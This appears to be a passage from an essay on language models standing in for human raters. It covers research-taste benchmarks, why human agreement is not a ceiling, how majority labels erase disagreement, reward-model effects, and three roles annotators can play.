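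Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal out of two 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, a researcher's agreement with the two researchers in the other pair was 49%. Agreement rose only among judgements made with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. It was 83% for strong-confidence judgements where the scores differed by at least two points, but fewer than twenty pairs of proposals met both conditions.

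To get more pairs, the team also compared proposals written for different questions. The benchmark has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals, each labelled with one confident researcher's preference. To estimate how well another expert would do, the team drew a score for each proposal from the two researchers who had not taken part in the labeller's discussion. Excluding ties, the proposal with the higher score was the one the labeller preferred 77% of the time.

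The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%. A model whose preferences were unrelated to the experts' would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so the best of the 19 could have come close to 60% by luck alone. There is some evidence that the result for the leading model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was not just luck. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on each pair, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. None of the models released after Fable 5, such as Claude Opus 5, scored clearly better than chance.

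The models failed partly for reasons that had little to do with research judgement. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although they, like the researchers, were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. That is only about three more pairs judged correctly, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

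Models can do much better when results decide the score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and had them plan experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same results as the best human attempts with less than half the compute, although the margin of error is wide. This doesn't contradict TASTE, because planning experiments on a given problem is a different skill from choosing the problem. But it does point to a limit of any test based on agreement. If a model and an expert prefer different proposals in TASTE, the model may still be right. Someone would have to carry out both proposals to find out, and even then people might disagree about which result mattered more.

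### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, without being wiser than any of them. Agreement between people is therefore not a ceiling on a model's score, though researchers often treat it as one. If 87 of 100 experts prefer the same proposal in every pair, two experts chosen at random will agree 0.87² + 0.13² = 77% of the time, the figure estimated for TASTE. A model that always picks the majority's favourite will match a random expert 87% of the time, because only the expert can depart from the majority.

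The figure also depends on which cases the researchers keep. TASTE's 77% applies to pairs on which one expert was sure and saw a clear difference. If experts agree only 53% of the time, as they did at first, then by the same calculation even a perfect predictor of the majority would match a single expert just 62% of the time. Selecting clear cases makes a benchmark more informative about models, but it removes the disagreements that a faithful simulation of experts would need to reproduce.

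Many of those disagreements were differences of judgment rather than mistakes. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the causes. In 32% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, both found it confusing, or one didn't know of earlier work. In 44%, the researchers expected different results from the experiment or weighed its importance, feasibility and novelty differently. Rereading the proposal can't settle how much weight each of those criteria should get.

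### What one label leaves out

A dataset can lose disagreement even when people supplied all the judgements. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* tests whether language models judge the safety of a request in context as people do. About 21 people judged each of its 900 items, and the majority's verdict became the item's human label. A vote of 11 to 10 therefore produces the same label as a vote of 21 to 0, and a model that gives the same answer as the ten is marked wrong.

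The same thing happens when a consistent simulated annotator replaces a crowd. Suppose 100 people compare two explanations of how vaccines work, and 60 prefer the longer one, A, to the shorter one, B. Half of the people are beginners, of whom 45 prefer A. The other half are doctors, of whom only 15 do. A program could simulate this crowd in four ways:

| How the program chooses | Votes for A out of 100 | Chance of matching a random person |
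|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority's choice | 100 | 60% |
| Picks A at random 60% of the time | 60 on average | 52% |
| Gives the majority's choice within each group | 50 | 80% |
| Picks A at random 90% of the time for beginners and 30% for doctors | 60 on average | 70% |

The second program reproduces the vote and the first does not, yet the first agrees with individuals more often (60% against 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%). Anyone who chooses a simulator by its agreement with individuals will therefore tend to pick one that leaves out disagreement. This also happens within groups. The third program matches individuals best, but its output doesn't show that five beginners prefer B and fifteen doctors prefer A.

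Unanimous and split labels also affect a reward model differently. If every label favours A, a reward model that uses the Bradley–Terry formula can always improve its fit by widening the gap between the two scores. If the labels split 60 to 40, the best-fitting gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. This gap reflects how divided people are, but a chatbot trained to get the highest possible score will still give everyone A and disappoint 40 people out of 100. A separate reward model for each group would learn that beginners prefer A and doctors prefer B. A chatbot that knew which group a user belonged to could then satisfy 80 of the 100.

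Random sampling also has the less obvious flaw of losing minorities with consistent preferences when the same people answer many questions. Suppose the same 40 out of 100 people prefer the shorter answer on all ten questions of a survey. A program that picks the shorter answer with a 40% chance each time will get every percentage right, but each simulated person has only a 0.4¹⁰ chance, or about one in ten thousand, of picking the shorter answer all ten times.

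Modelling groups or individuals avoids this if the model has accurate information about how they differ. Ni and colleagues found that language models estimate the size of a disagreement poorly, so this information is hard to get from a model alone. Examples of people's past choices may help, but they can also produce caricatures. When Baig and colleagues showed models some of the researchers' earlier preferences, the models often relied on simple rules, such as ones based on which techniques a particular researcher liked. Simulated users in the writing-style study also expressed their tastes more strongly than people did.

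### Three reasons to ask people

How much harm a missing minority does depends on why anybody asked the raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can have when their judgements shape a language model. They can extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They can supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, so that their decision gives the designers a reason to act whether or not it is correct. Each role calls for different raters and a different way of handling disagreement:

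| Role | Whom to ask | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to answer as the designers would | Treat it as noise; one label is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Treat it as error; a majority vote can be defended |
| Evidence about a community's views | People who know those views, or a representative sample | Keep the percentages, which are the answer |
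| Authority | A random or representative sample, with the designers' consent | Settle it by a fair procedure, such as majority rule |

In the vaccine example, suppose the raters are 80 beginners and 20 doctors, although the chatbot's users are half and half. A simple count gives A 78% of the votes. Weighting the groups by their share of users brings this back to 60%. Designers who only want to extend their own judgement have little reason to weight the votes, but the weighting matters if the raters are supposed to represent the users.

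A language model can fill the first role well, at least for judgements the designers can put into words. They can write down their principles, compare the model's labels with their own on a sample, and overrule the model when they disagree. Many human raters in the experiments so far also had this role. The contractors of 2017 worked from the researchers' written guide, and AlpacaFarm selected raters whose answers matched the researchers' own. Designers who replace such raters with a model lose no independent opinion they wanted, but they may lose the objections of a rater who notices that the guide is wrong.

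The more accurate a model is, the stronger its answer is as evidence about a fact, but asking it repeatedly adds little. A majority vote corrects errors that people make independently, but a model repeats most of its mistakes. If its usual answer is right on 60% of questions, the majority of 101 answers will still be right on about 60%. Simulated experts that all run on one model therefore shouldn't count as independent experts.

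Evidence about a community's views is harder to simulate. A model can forecast how people will answer, but unless researchers check the forecast against a human sample, the simulated rating is evidence only about the model. The τ-bench study made such a check and found that GPT-5.1 overestimated people's satisfaction. The wording of the question also matters. A person asked "Which answer do you prefer?" can report her own preference, whereas a simulator has to predict how others would answer. Its prediction is easier to score when the prompt asks for it directly, as in Ni and colleagues' experiments with percentages.

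On Coyne's account, raters can have authority because they are a fair sample of the population and the designers have agreed to be bound by their ratings. Accurate prediction can't confer that authority, just as a perfect election forecast doesn't put anyone in office. A language model is not a member of the population, even when a prompt tells it to answer "as a representative of the community".

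Paid raters seldom meet these conditions either. Researchers often recruit them from one website, screen out those who disagree too much, and can ignore the result. A simulator that represented older people, minorities and speakers of other languages might reflect the public better than such a pool. People could also delegate some decisions to a model of themselves, as they let a proxy vote for them at a meeting. But the model's authority would then come from their consent, so somebody would have to ask for it and give them a way to withdraw it.

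The reply is stronger for experiments, because votes in an experiment don't need authority. Suppose a company wants to compare three ways of combining a thousand citizens' votes before it asks real citizens. Simulated citizens could show that one rule lets a small majority win every time and another lets a minority block everything. Their votes only have to be realistic, including how the same person votes on different questions and how people change their minds after talking to one another. The company can measure both in a small human sample first. If the simulated minority agrees with the majority too readily, as the simulated customers did with the agent, the experiment will make simple majority rule look fairer than it is.
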